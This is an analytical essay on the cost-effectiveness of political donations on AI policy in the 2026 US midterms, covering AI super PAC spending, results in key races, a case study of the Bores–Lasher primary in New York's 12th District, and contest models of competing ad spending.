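About 35 to 55 House members have retired or run for another office at each recent election. Cook rated 354 House seats, or about four in five, as solid for one party, so 28 to 45 of the open seats are likely to be safe. If the outcome is in doubt in two-thirds of their primaries, that gives 20 to 30 contests. Adding ten incumbents in safe seats who face serious primary challengers and five close Senate primaries brings the total to between 35 and 45. The two-thirds share, the ten incumbents and the five Senate primaries are guesses, and the true total could be anywhere from 25 to 60.

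AI groups have already spent money on races of this kind. When Representative Michael McCaul of Texas retired, American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, who won the nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million in total supporting at least seven Texas candidates for Congress.

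### Races in which AI policy is at stake

A close race is worth an AI safety donor's money only if the candidates would act differently on AI once elected, which is hard to tell in most races. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a consensus in both parties that Congress needs to set more rules for AI. That makes a good law more likely, but it leaves fewer races with a clearly better candidate. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that by the autumn, some candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. A donor then has to judge which of them would do any work on the subject after the election.

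The difference was unusually clear in Colorado's 8th District. Manny Rutinel, the Democratic candidate, had sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law as a state legislator. The Public First network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on AI regulation, had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary.

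The contrast was harder to see in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future supported Democrat Jared Moskowitz and the other big network, Public First, supported Republican Scott Singer. An endorsement shows which candidate a network prefers, but the winner may still do little about AI.

The following estimate assumes that one in ten competitive general elections and one in four contested primaries include a credible safety advocate whose position on AI clearly differs from an opponent's. The share is higher for primaries because open seats attract state legislators who have already worked on AI bills, and because party loyalty doesn't decide the result.

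| Contest | In real doubt | Assumed share with a clear choice on AI | Worth a safety donor's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| House general elections | 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| Senate general elections | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Primaries in safe seats | 40 | 1 in 4 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 16 |

Halving the assumed shares lowers the total to eight, and doubling them raises it to 32. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, offers a rough check. It had more money than it could use and entered 18 competitive contests in the 2026 cycle, 14 of them primaries or runoffs. It also looks for races in which the candidates differ on a single technical issue, so a total in the teens seems reasonable for AI.

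A donor who divided $1 billion equally among 16 contests would spend about $63 million on each. The cryptocurrency industry spent about that much on the 2026 Senate race in Ohio, a state of nearly 12 million people, and had never spent more on any race. Most of the 16 would be House contests, with electorates a small fraction of Ohio's.

### What the AI networks spent and what happened

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50.2 million was meant to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million Republicans. The total includes spending by Leading the Future, Public First and smaller groups.

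*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that those two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and, by late October, only $8.5 million on general elections. Of the primary money, $21.3 million was spent on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Sledge calculated that just 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. If that share applies to the two networks' combined $59 million, they spent about $3 million on those races.

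White counts nearly three-quarters of tech money as spent on competitive races. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sledge's figure, because White combines AI money with cryptocurrency money and includes close primaries, while Sledge counts only AI money in general elections.

Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give the spending and results in the closest races. The main ones are:

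| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data-centre super PAC | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25 | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
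| Montana 1 | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which favours AI regulation: $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |

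Party explains these results better than AI money does. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever network had supported them, in a year when Democrats gained about 40 House seats. Public First could claim Rutinel's win in Colorado as a victory, but he may well have won without its help.

The sums were also too small to overcome a national swing. At Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's estimate of $200 per vote in Senate races, $4.8 million would have gained Graham about 24,000 votes. If all of them came from the opponent, the margin would have moved by 48,000. Graham lost by 4.4 points, or about 75,000 votes if turnout matched South Carolina's 1.7 million in 2022, and some of the money had gone into the primary runoff. The loss is therefore consistent with ads working about as well as they did in earlier elections.

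### Why Leading the Future left money unspent

Leading the Future had $34 million on hand in October and had spent $7.4 million on general elections by October 26. It eventually spent about $10 million on them, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The best-funded group in AI politics kept a lot of money back in the last weeks before an election, which is strange if politics can easily absorb large sums.

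Leading the Future may have run out of good targets. There were about 60 close general elections, but a group that wants allies in both parties has reason to avoid most of them. Close races decide which party controls Congress, so helping one candidate angers the other party's leaders. By October, forecasters expected Democrats to win the House, so helping a Republican ally win a close race might have lost the group goodwill with the new majority. The two networks also put 42 percent of their primary money into one House district, which suggests that targets were scarce.

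Sledge attributes this to the public having turned against AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. The election results fit this account. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina used the nickname "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

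Hostility also explains why Leading the Future kept spending in safe seats, where a candidate can take AI money without much risk of losing. But it can't explain why Public First, which supports the regulation that voters say they want, had spent only about $1.1 million on general elections by 26 October. Public First had already spent about $15 million on Bores and was barred from using Anthropic's $40 million on elections, so it may have had less money available than its fundraising total implied.

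The network may also have been saving money to use later, such as in 2028, and a large balance may make legislators wary in the meantime. Fairshake and its allies kept money back too. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts the cryptocurrency groups' funds at roughly $260 million, which would leave up to $90 million unspent. After the New York primary, a co-founder of Leading the Future told Axios that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

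These explanations are compatible, and the spending records can't separate them. Hostility to AI seems most important for Leading the Future, since it explains why the group retreated from close races but kept spending in safe ones. Safety donors should put more weight on the shortage of targets, because public anger at AI companies may help the candidates they support but doesn't create more districts with a close race and a credible safety advocate.

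### Fairshake's record and the case for safe seats

Political groups often cite their win rates as evidence that their money works. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 cycle, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

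Fairshake won 56 percent of its competitive races, and the 74 favourites it backed raised its overall win rate to 91 percent. If it had made small purchases in another 74 safe races, that rate would have risen to 95 percent without changing who sits in Congress.

Its record was better in primaries than in general elections. It won one of four competitive general elections, which implies it won nine of 14 competitive primaries and runoffs. Cryptocurrency super PACs as a whole spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it backing winners. This fits the evidence that ads work best when voters know little about the candidates, but supports it only weakly, because the groups chose whom to back and could have picked candidates who were already ahead.

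Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs often spend small sums in safe seats. White found that they spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in question and 44 competitive ones. The safe contests accounted for only 18 percent of the money, an average of about $420,000 each. Cryptocurrency groups spent nearly the same amount, about $150,000, in each of 26 seats.

The industries' case for this spending is that it buys goodwill. A candidate who would have won anyway may be grateful for the support, or may vote with the industry in the hope of getting it next time. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $1 million on each of three Democratic incumbents in safe or likely seats, all of whom had voted for the industry's two main bills. Sledge told The Intercept that AI groups may want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop regulation.

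If goodwill works, it is cheap, and members in safe seats are likely to stay in Congress long enough to gain power. But there is little evidence on how much goodwill changes their votes. The three Democrats had already voted for the industry's bills, so the spending may have rewarded views they already held.

AI safety donors can't usefully spend much money on legislators. About 80 members sit on the main commerce committees of the House and Senate, which handle much of the legislation on AI. Spending $150,000 on each of them would cost $12 million. Spending ten times as much would be unlikely to earn ten times as much goodwill.

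Fairshake also tries to win votes by making legislators afraid to oppose it. In 2024 it took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which gave other politicians reason to fear the same treatment. The industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning in 2026, and he won. Legislators now have less reason to be afraid, so the threat will probably have less influence in the next Congress.

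### The votes that decide a bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of senators vote to end it. Democrats held 47 seats before the election and gained at least seven, with Alaska and Mississippi still undecided the next morning. They will have 54 to 56 senators, so a bill that every Democrat supports will need four to six Republican votes.

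An added ally is worth most when a bill is close to this threshold. Suppose that the other 99 senators are expected to supply a certain number of votes for a bill, and that the actual number varies around this expectation in a bell curve with a standard deviation of four. One more vote changes the outcome only if exactly 59 others support the bill:

| Expected votes from the other 99 senators | Chance that one more ally decides the outcome |
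|---|---|
| 59 | 10% |
| 54 | 4.6% |
| 49 | 0.4% |

At an expected 69 votes, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is again 0.4 percent, because the bill would almost certainly pass anyway. The same arithmetic applies to votes in an election, and a donor has to do both calculations. If ads raise an allied Senate candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, they raise the chance of passing a bill by about one percentage point if the bill is at the threshold, and by about 0.04 points if it is ten votes short.

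A donor who helps elect one more Democrat to the House should not expect that member's vote to be decisive, because the majority is so large. If Democrats have 258 members, they can lose 40 of them on a bill and still have the 218 votes needed to pass it.

President Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 32 Republican representatives to reach that. Even several more allies would probably not be enough to pass a safety bill that the president opposes.

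Under the same rules, 41 senators can block most legislation, so a group that opposes federal AI safeguards needs far fewer allies than one that supports them. Safety donors have the same advantage when they try to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. With at least 54 Democrats in the Senate, 13 could support such a bill and the rest could still block it.

The senators who matter most for a new safety law are the Republicans most likely to supply the fourth to sixth votes. A donor can't know who they are, but a list of about ten would probably include them. Only a third of the Senate faces election every two years, so perhaps three or four of the ten will be on the ballot in 2028. Defeating a persuadable Republican is also unlikely to gain Republican support. Election money is therefore a poor way to influence most of them.

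### Chairs, leaders and champions

Bills often die before any of these votes. A committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a committee vote, and party leaders largely control which ones reach the full House or Senate. If each chamber has about five committees that matter for AI, their chairs and senior minority members are about 20 legislators. Party leaders add about five, and the ten persuadable senators bring the total to about 35 out of 535.

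Most chairs and leaders come from safe seats, because it takes many election wins to reach those positions. Even when a donor helps keep one in office, the position depends on which party holds the majority. Cryptocurrency groups spent $1.9 million trying to reelect Representative Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. He lost, but a Democrat would have taken the chair even if he had won. Fairshake spent $13.5 million opposing Senator Ricketts's challenger in Nebraska. Ricketts kept his seat and can remain an ally on the Senate Banking Committee, but he will now be in the minority.

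A new member with no seniority can still matter by writing legislation, even if their own vote is never decisive. Legislators have small staffs and many subjects to cover, and few know much about AI. A member who does can work out what a law should require, find a co-sponsor in the other party and have a text ready when an accident or a scandal makes Congress want to act. The member can also try to add safeguards to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

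The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, which suggests that it thought a single legislator's bill could make a difference. Axios describes the bill as an early target of the White House's campaign against state AI laws. Fiefia refused to back down on AI safety and won election to the state Senate in 2026.

Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills every two years, and only a few percent become law. A legislator who champions AI safety but has no allies among committee chairs and party leaders may write good bills that never get a hearing, which is one argument for combining election spending with lobbying.

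The first champion is also worth much more than the tenth. Once one member has written a strong bill, a second is most useful in the other party or the other chamber, where the first has less influence. Once Congress has four to eight champions, spread across both parties and the main committees, another might add little beyond a vote. A donor could look for champions in the roughly ten promising primaries each election cycle, but would have little reason to keep spending at the same rate once several were in office.

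## When opponents spend too: New York's 12th District in 2026

The advertising studies measure what candidates gain by airing more ads than their opponents. A donor can't be sure of buying that lead, because the opponents' allies can buy ads too. The Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, was the first race in which the two AI networks spent heavily against each other. A donation was worth much less at the end of that campaign than at the start.

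The two sides fought over Alex Bores, a state assembly member. He wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety requirements for companies developing the most advanced AI. In October 2025 he entered the race to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

### The first estimate

On the day Bores announced his candidacy, Eric Neyman, who compares political donations by their likely effect on AI safety, published an estimate that Bores had a 20 percent chance of winning. He calculated that another $85,000 donated that day would raise that chance by one percentage point, and thought there was an even chance that the true cost was between $40,000 and $170,000.

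Neyman first estimated the chance that a small number of votes would decide the race. He simulated the result many times, with Bores averaging 25 percent of the vote and the favourite, fellow assembly member Micah Lasher, averaging 35. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45 percent of the simulations. About 90,000 people had voted in each recent primary, so 1,000 votes equalled about 1.1 points. The chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes was therefore about 1.6 percent.

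Neyman then estimated the cost of gaining a vote. His rule of thumb was $100 in a primary that gets little news coverage, and he tripled it for this race, partly because advertising in New York is expensive. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which works out to about $190,000 per point.

Early donations, unlike advertising, can also help a candidate win endorsements, because politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win and judge this partly by early fundraising. Neyman therefore counted a launch-day dollar as worth 2.5 ordinary dollars and a dollar given later in 2025 as worth two, which lowered the estimated cost of a point to about $75,000 and $95,000 respectively.

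Finally, Neyman considered that the industry's super PAC might spend more against Bores the more Bores raised. He guessed that it would spend about $2 million if it entered the race, and that its likely reaction made donations about 10 percent less effective. This brought the cost of a point to $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 for the rest of the year.

Michael Dickens rebuilt the model, replacing most of Neyman's single guesses with ranges. For donations after launch day in 2025, his 50 percent range for the cost of a point was $36,000 to $380,000, proportionally roughly twice as wide as the range he inferred for Neyman. Most of the uncertainty came from the price of a vote. Neyman had warned that he had no good source for the $100 figure. Dickens searched the literature briefly and found the figure reasonable, but could not narrow the range much.

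Dickens also suspected that the 10 percent discount for the opposition was too small, but he kept it because he had no evidence for another number. One reason he did not worry more was his mistaken belief that super PACs could not advertise directly for or against a candidate. The industry's super PAC went on to spend about four times what Neyman had guessed.

### The estimate six months later

Leading the Future declared Bores its top target in November 2025. In April 2026, two months before the primary, Neyman revised his figures in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He now thought a $3,500 donation would win about five votes, compared with about 12 in his original model, and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. By his estimates, the cost of a vote had risen from about $290 to $700, and the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage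 point had risen from $85,000 to nearly $350,000.

A reader pointed out that the update did not explain this fourfold rise, and Neyman added a breakdown:

| Change since October | Effect on the cost of one point |
|---|---|
| Donations no longer helped to attract endorsements | × 2.5 |
| More money in the race, and a lower opinion of campaign spending generally | × 2.5 |
| A better chance that the race would be very close | ÷ 1.5 |
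| Combined | × 4.2 |

Opponents had little to do with the first change, which Neyman had expected from the start because the last fundraising report before the primary covered the period to 31 March. Excluding the value of endorsements, the cost of a point rose by two-thirds, from about $210,000 to $350,000. Crowding explains at most the second factor of 2.5, and some of that reflects Neyman's lower estimate of what campaign spending achieves in any race.

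Neyman also thought the attacks had helped Bores. Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on ads against him, and newspapers and podcasts responded by covering a House candidate they would normally have ignored. Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chances to 30 percent, the same as the price on prediction markets. This fits the evidence from presidential primaries that attacks can help candidates who start low in the polls.

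### How the spending grew

Most of the money arrived after Neyman's update. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) describes the first response by Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, in February. Transformer gives totals for March in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and for early June in its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gives a count from six days before the vote. The final figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

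| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| March | $1.95 million | $0.60 million |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | more than $10 million |
| Final | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

Bores's opponents spent first, and his allies later overtook them. Between early June and the vote on 23 June, his allies added $13.8 million and Leading the Future added $4.0 million, or 29 cents for each dollar his allies added. Leading the Future therefore didn't try to match them.

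But Bores had another wealthy opponent in Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Bloomberg had announced $5 million in support of Lasher by April, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts his eventual contribution at $10 million. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent about $18.2 million against Bores or for Lasher, nearly as much as the AI groups spent for Bores. Nothing in the public record shows whether Bloomberg doubled his support because of the AI money. If he did, Bores's opponents added about 65 cents for each extra dollar from Bores's allies.

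Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. If turnout was near the usual 90,000, the gap was about 3,700 votes, and the AI committees had spent about $300 per vote cast. Neyman had originally expected $300 to be enough to win over one voter.

### Why the published totals differ

Accounts of the race give totals between $19 million and more than $40 million, mostly because they count different groups:

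| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $19.3 million | All AI safety committees, for Bores |
| $21.3 million | Public First and Leading the Future only, for and against |
| About $23 million | The same two networks, with a higher figure for Public First |
| $27.4 million | All AI committees, for and against |
| More than $40 million | All outside groups, whatever their cause |

The lowest total counts only one side's share of the $27.4 million. The largest, from *AI Super PAC’s First Major Target Loses New York Congressional Primary* (Yildirim, 2026), also includes spending by groups with no interest in AI. Bloomberg's $10 million would account for most of the difference.

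The two middle figures are harder to reconcile. Stan gives about $15 million for Public First and $8.1 million for Leading the Future. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two combined, which leaves about $13.2 million for Public First. Stan's figure seems closer once the smaller committees are counted. Chris Larsen, who funds You Can Push Back, pledged $3.5 million. Dream NYC had spent about $0.6 million by early June, and Guardrails Alliance reported $285,000 that month. Adding these to Stan's $15 million gives $19.4 million, almost exactly the total for Bores.

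Repeated entries in the filings may explain Sledge's lower figure. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists about $4.2 million in individual purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC between 12 and 18 June. These include four digital ad buys of $294,142 each on one day and five of $114,285 each on the next. If each set of identical same-day entries were a single purchase, the week's total would be about $2.1 million lower, which is more than the difference between Sledge's and Stan's figures. But a committee can buy the same package several times, so the higher figure may well be right.

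### A model of two-sided spending

Economists often model contests like this with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock, in which the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides' spending. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side wins with probability

*p* = *xʳ*/(*xʳ* + *yʳ*)

The exponent *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. It is unrelated to the *r* used earlier for the value of a donor's best alternative. Doubling one side's spending multiplies its odds of winning by 2*ʳ*. If *r* is 0.2, that is a factor of 1.15, which raises its chance of winning an even race from 50 to about 53.5 percent.

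The marginal return, or the extra chance of winning from one more dollar, is

*r* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest in an even race. Dividing by *x* means that a dollar achieves less when a side has already spent a lot, because it increases that side's total by a smaller percentage. For two equally matched sides and an *r* of 0.2:

| Spending by each side | Effect of another $100,000 on one side | Cost of one percentage point |
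|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5 points | $200,000 |
| $10 million | 0.05 points | $2 million |
| $20 million | 0.025 points | $4 million |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but at $1 million a side it gives about the same cost per point as Neyman's October estimate before he adjusted for endorsements. A higher *r* would make every dollar more effective, but another $100,000 would still have a tenth as much effect at $10 million a side as at $1 million.

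The model also shows why large leads in spending attract a response. The side that is behind can undo much of its rival's gain for a fraction of what the rival spent. If one side raises its spending from $1 million to $10 million while the other stays at $1 million, the first side's chance of winning rises from 50 to 61 percent. Another $100,000 would then add less than 0.05 percentage points to that side's chance, but almost 0.5 points to the other side's.

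How much each side spends depends on how much it values winning. If both value a win at *V* dollars and each spends until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, each spends *rV*/4. With an *r* of 0.2, each side would spend $10 million on a win it valued at $200 million. If national attention then doubled that value for both sides, each would spend $20 million and the odds would still be even.

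### Whether the model fits the advertising evidence

The advertising studies point to a formula based on the difference between the two sides' ad totals, not the ratio. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found that a candidate's vote share rises roughly in a straight line with that difference. A lead of 500 ads has about the same effect whether the totals are 1,000 and 500 or 5,000 and 4,500. If each ad costs the same, an extra $100,000 is worth as much when both sides have spent $10 million as when both have spent $1 million.

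Under both approaches, matched escalation is futile, because when both sides add $9 million, neither the ratio nor the difference between their spending changes. The approaches differ on what happens if one side then stops. Under the ratio model, it loses little by saving its next $100,000. The linear evidence suggests that it would lose as much as it would have before the escalation, so both sides may have good reason to keep spending even though neither gains an advantage.

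The effect of a donation therefore depends on how the opponent reacts. In the linear case, a dollar keeps 71 percent of its effect if the other side adds 29 cents in response, and 35 percent if it adds 65 cents. Even 35 percent is far better than the 10 percent left in the ratio model, but both figures are much worse than the 90 percent left by Neyman's original discount.

Votes can't keep rising in proportion to spending at every level in a small electorate. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, the $18.7 million that Bores's allies spent after March would have won almost 27,000 votes, or 30 percent of the usual turnout. Bores's support grew by about 15 points from the 20 percent he had in a March poll for Public First Action, half the gain that price implies. Opposing ads may have offset the rest, or later ads may have won fewer votes per dollar. Super PAC ads may also never have won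 votes as cheaply as the campaign's own.

One race can't show which of these explanations is right, and the House data include few campaigns this large. A constant return is a reasonable assumption for the first few million dollars in a House primary, but some decline is likely by $10 million a side. A tenfold decline is possible, but that figure comes from the shape of the formula and nobody has measured it.

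### Money without a matching opponent

Carrick Flynn's 2022 defeat shows that heavy spending can fail even without a rival network. Flynn, a pandemic prevention researcher who had never held office, ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th District. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, far more than anyone spent for his rivals. He finished second, with about half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas.

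One donor who gave to both Flynn and Bores later wrote that Flynn lost "not for lack of funding". The donor's main lesson was to check early whether a candidate appeals to local voters, for example by whether they have already won an election in the area. Bores met that standard and came much closer to winning than Flynn did.

The contest model can allow for this by multiplying each side's spending by a measure of the candidate's strength. With an *r* of 0.2, a tenfold lead in money multiplies a candidate's odds by only 1.6. A rival who would be a two-to-one favourite at equal spending would still have a 56 percent chance of winning when outspent ten to one. A donor with another million dollars to give may gain more from finding a stronger candidate than from adding to a weak one's lead in advertising.

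### Whether the money for Bores was worth it

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, regards the escalation as a waste. In *The Flood*, he argues that it raised Bores's profile and national interest in tech money but did not change the expected winner. He compares the pattern to homeostasis, the process by which a body resists changes to its temperature or chemistry. The more visibly one group of donors pushes, the more resistance it provokes, and the resistance can cost much less than the push.

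Leicht is more worried about the effect outside the district. Money from the AI networks tends to make any race about AI, and he reports that congressional leaders have responded by encouraging members to take no position on it. Some early donors also disliked that their money was drawn into a fight that mainly profited consultants and made ads more expensive. He would prefer many safety groups with different politics, so that supporting a candidate doesn't automatically make that candidate a target for the other side.

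Lasher, who won the primary, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. On primary night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. Electing Bores would therefore have changed few votes in Congress. Safety donors were paying for the difference between a reliable supporter and someone who would make AI his first priority. That difference may be large, because few members of Congress know the subject, but it is worth less than taking a seat from an opponent of regulation.

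According to Leicht, the operatives who spent the money say they were trying to keep Leading the Future from gaining Fairshake's reputation for ending the careers of politicians its donors dislike. In The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, a Jobs and Democracy spokesperson similarly said that candidates who champion AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Other legislators were watching to see whether anyone would help Bores, and his campaign showed that someone who wrote an AI law could expect millions of dollars in support.

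This argument is good for the early millions but weaker for the last $13.8 million, because by early June Bores's allies had already outspent his attackers and nobody could say he stood alone. After that, more money was useful mainly if it helped him win. The polls suggested a head-to-head race with Lasher. With opposing spending held fixed, the ratio model implies that the last $13.8 million raised Bores's chances by about six percentage points. At Neyman's April price, it would have raised them by up to 39 points, though somewhat less in practice because each additional point is harder to gain as a candidate pulls ahead.

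In the first case, the donors paid the equivalent of about $230 million for one additional champion in Congress, and in the second, about $35 million. A member who could lead on AI and whose victory would embarrass the industry might be worth $35 million, but $230 million is hard to justify when far less money might help several candidates in cheaper primaries.

### Money that works without being spent

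Leading the Future could benefit from the result in New York without changing it. Neyman argues that the group targeted an underdog to take credit for a defeat that was likely anyway. He thinks it was following Fairshake's 2024 campaign against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, whose loss made other politicians wary of regulating cryptocurrency. Brown and colleagues report that Bores warned the attacks would deter other lawmakers. In April, Neyman's contacts in Washington told him that the strategy was working and that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid positions that might lead the group to spend against them.

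Unspent money can deter many legislators at once. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its affiliates in the spring. The reserve could have paid for almost four more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Most of the 535 members of Congress would never have been targets, but none could be sure of that, and the group could maintain the threat without buying ads.

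The threat is greatest for whoever acts first. A legislator who sponsors a strong AI bill alone is an obvious target for a group that can afford four attacks. If 40 legislators sponsor it together, each has about a one in ten chance of being attacked. Safety groups can therefore reduce the threat to each sponsor by recruiting co-sponsors before a bill becomes public, which costs much less than answering the ads.

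Deterrence also depends on what legislators believe about past races. Neyman pointed out that they would have drawn a very different lesson from a Bores victory by one percent than from a defeat by one percent, although the two results would be almost the same evidence about the power of the money. A narrow win would have made Leading the Future's threat look empty. Both sides therefore have a reason to spend more on a prominent race than the seat itself is worth, but the losing side gets none of that extra value.

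The result gave neither group a clear win. Bores lost, but the winner supported the same law, and the attacks had made Bores nationally known. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had failed to win the bragging rights it wanted. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat. Axios found that candidates who favoured AI safety kept speaking out after the primary, and by the autumn some were competing to look tougher on AI. This is consistent with Leicht's account of cautious members in Washington, since candidates who need voters' attention have more to gain from an unpopular industry's attacks than incumbents in safe seats do.

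A clear public loss does more to weaken the threat posed by a war chest. Fairshake took credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio in 2024, but Brown won there in 2026 despite the industry's spending. The group will probably need to win another prominent race before the same sum is as intimidating as it was.

Safety donors could hold a reserve of their own to defend legislators the industry attacks. Its useful size depends mainly on how many attacks the other side can afford. Matching in each of four races what Leading the Future spent against Bores would cost about $33 million, whether donors had promised to defend ten legislators or a hundred. If the promise discouraged attacks, most of the money would remain available for the next election. A reserve can therefore absorb tens of millions of dollars once. After that, it needs new money each year only to replace what was spent or to keep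 up with a richer opponent.

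## Prices and crowding in the political advertising market

Studies of campaign advertising count ads rather than the dollars donors give. How many ads a dollar buys depends on the buyer, the city, and how close the election is. The price also rises when several groups want the same commercial breaks.

### The size of the market

Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion in the 2025–26 cycle, according to CNBC figures relayed in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). No midterm cycle had ever cost more than a presidential one before. Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, gives the main parts of the total, using data from the tracking company AdImpact:

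| Contests | Ad spending |
|---|---|
| Senate | nearly $3.4 billion |
| Downballot races | about $3.0 billion |
| Governor | $2.6 billion |
| House | more than $2.4 billion |

Nearly half of all the money went to California, Texas, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, including $600 million to the Texas Senate race alone. Advertisers spent $1.86 billion in 2025, a year without regular congressional elections.

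Even if all of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats went on ads, it would be only about 0.7 percent of this market and 1.4 percent of the advertising in House and Senate races. The market absorbed a much larger unexpected increase when House advertising exceeded AdImpact's forecast of about $2 billion by $400 million, five times everything the AI groups spent. A donor who added $1 billion would raise the national total by only 8 percent.

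Political advertisers buy ads in particular contests, not in the national market as a whole. House advertising averaged about $5.5 million per district, and AI committees spent $27.4 million on New York's 12th. If only about 16 contests per cycle are worth a safety donor's money, how much more advertising those 16 can absorb matters far more than the size of the $12 billion national market.

### Why super PACs pay more for the same ad

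In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a television station must sell time to candidates at the lowest rate it charges any advertiser for the same kind of slot. Super PACs pay whatever the station can get, and they tend to book late, when demand is highest.

Nichols and Kight (2026), in *GOP's war for eyeballs*, report what each party spent in three Senate races in early September 2026 and how many impressions it got. An impression is one viewing of an ad by one person. Dividing one figure by the other gives the price per thousand:

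| Senate race | Republican ads | Democratic ads |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | $74 | $29 |
| Ohio | $54 | $44 |
| North Carolina | $47 | $37 |

Republicans paid more because they relied on super PACs, while Democratic candidates had raised a lot of hard money. These averages understate the gap between super PAC and candidate prices, since each party's ads came from both. A rough correction is possible for Texas. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) shows that James Talarico's campaign paid for $16.6 million of about $26 million in Democratic ads there over two weeks, while Republican Ken Paxton's campaign paid for less than 1 percent of Republican ads. If Democratic groups paid the Republican price and the split between campaigns and outside groups was similar in early September, Talarico's campaign paid about $21 per thousand impressions, less than a third of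 the super PAC price.

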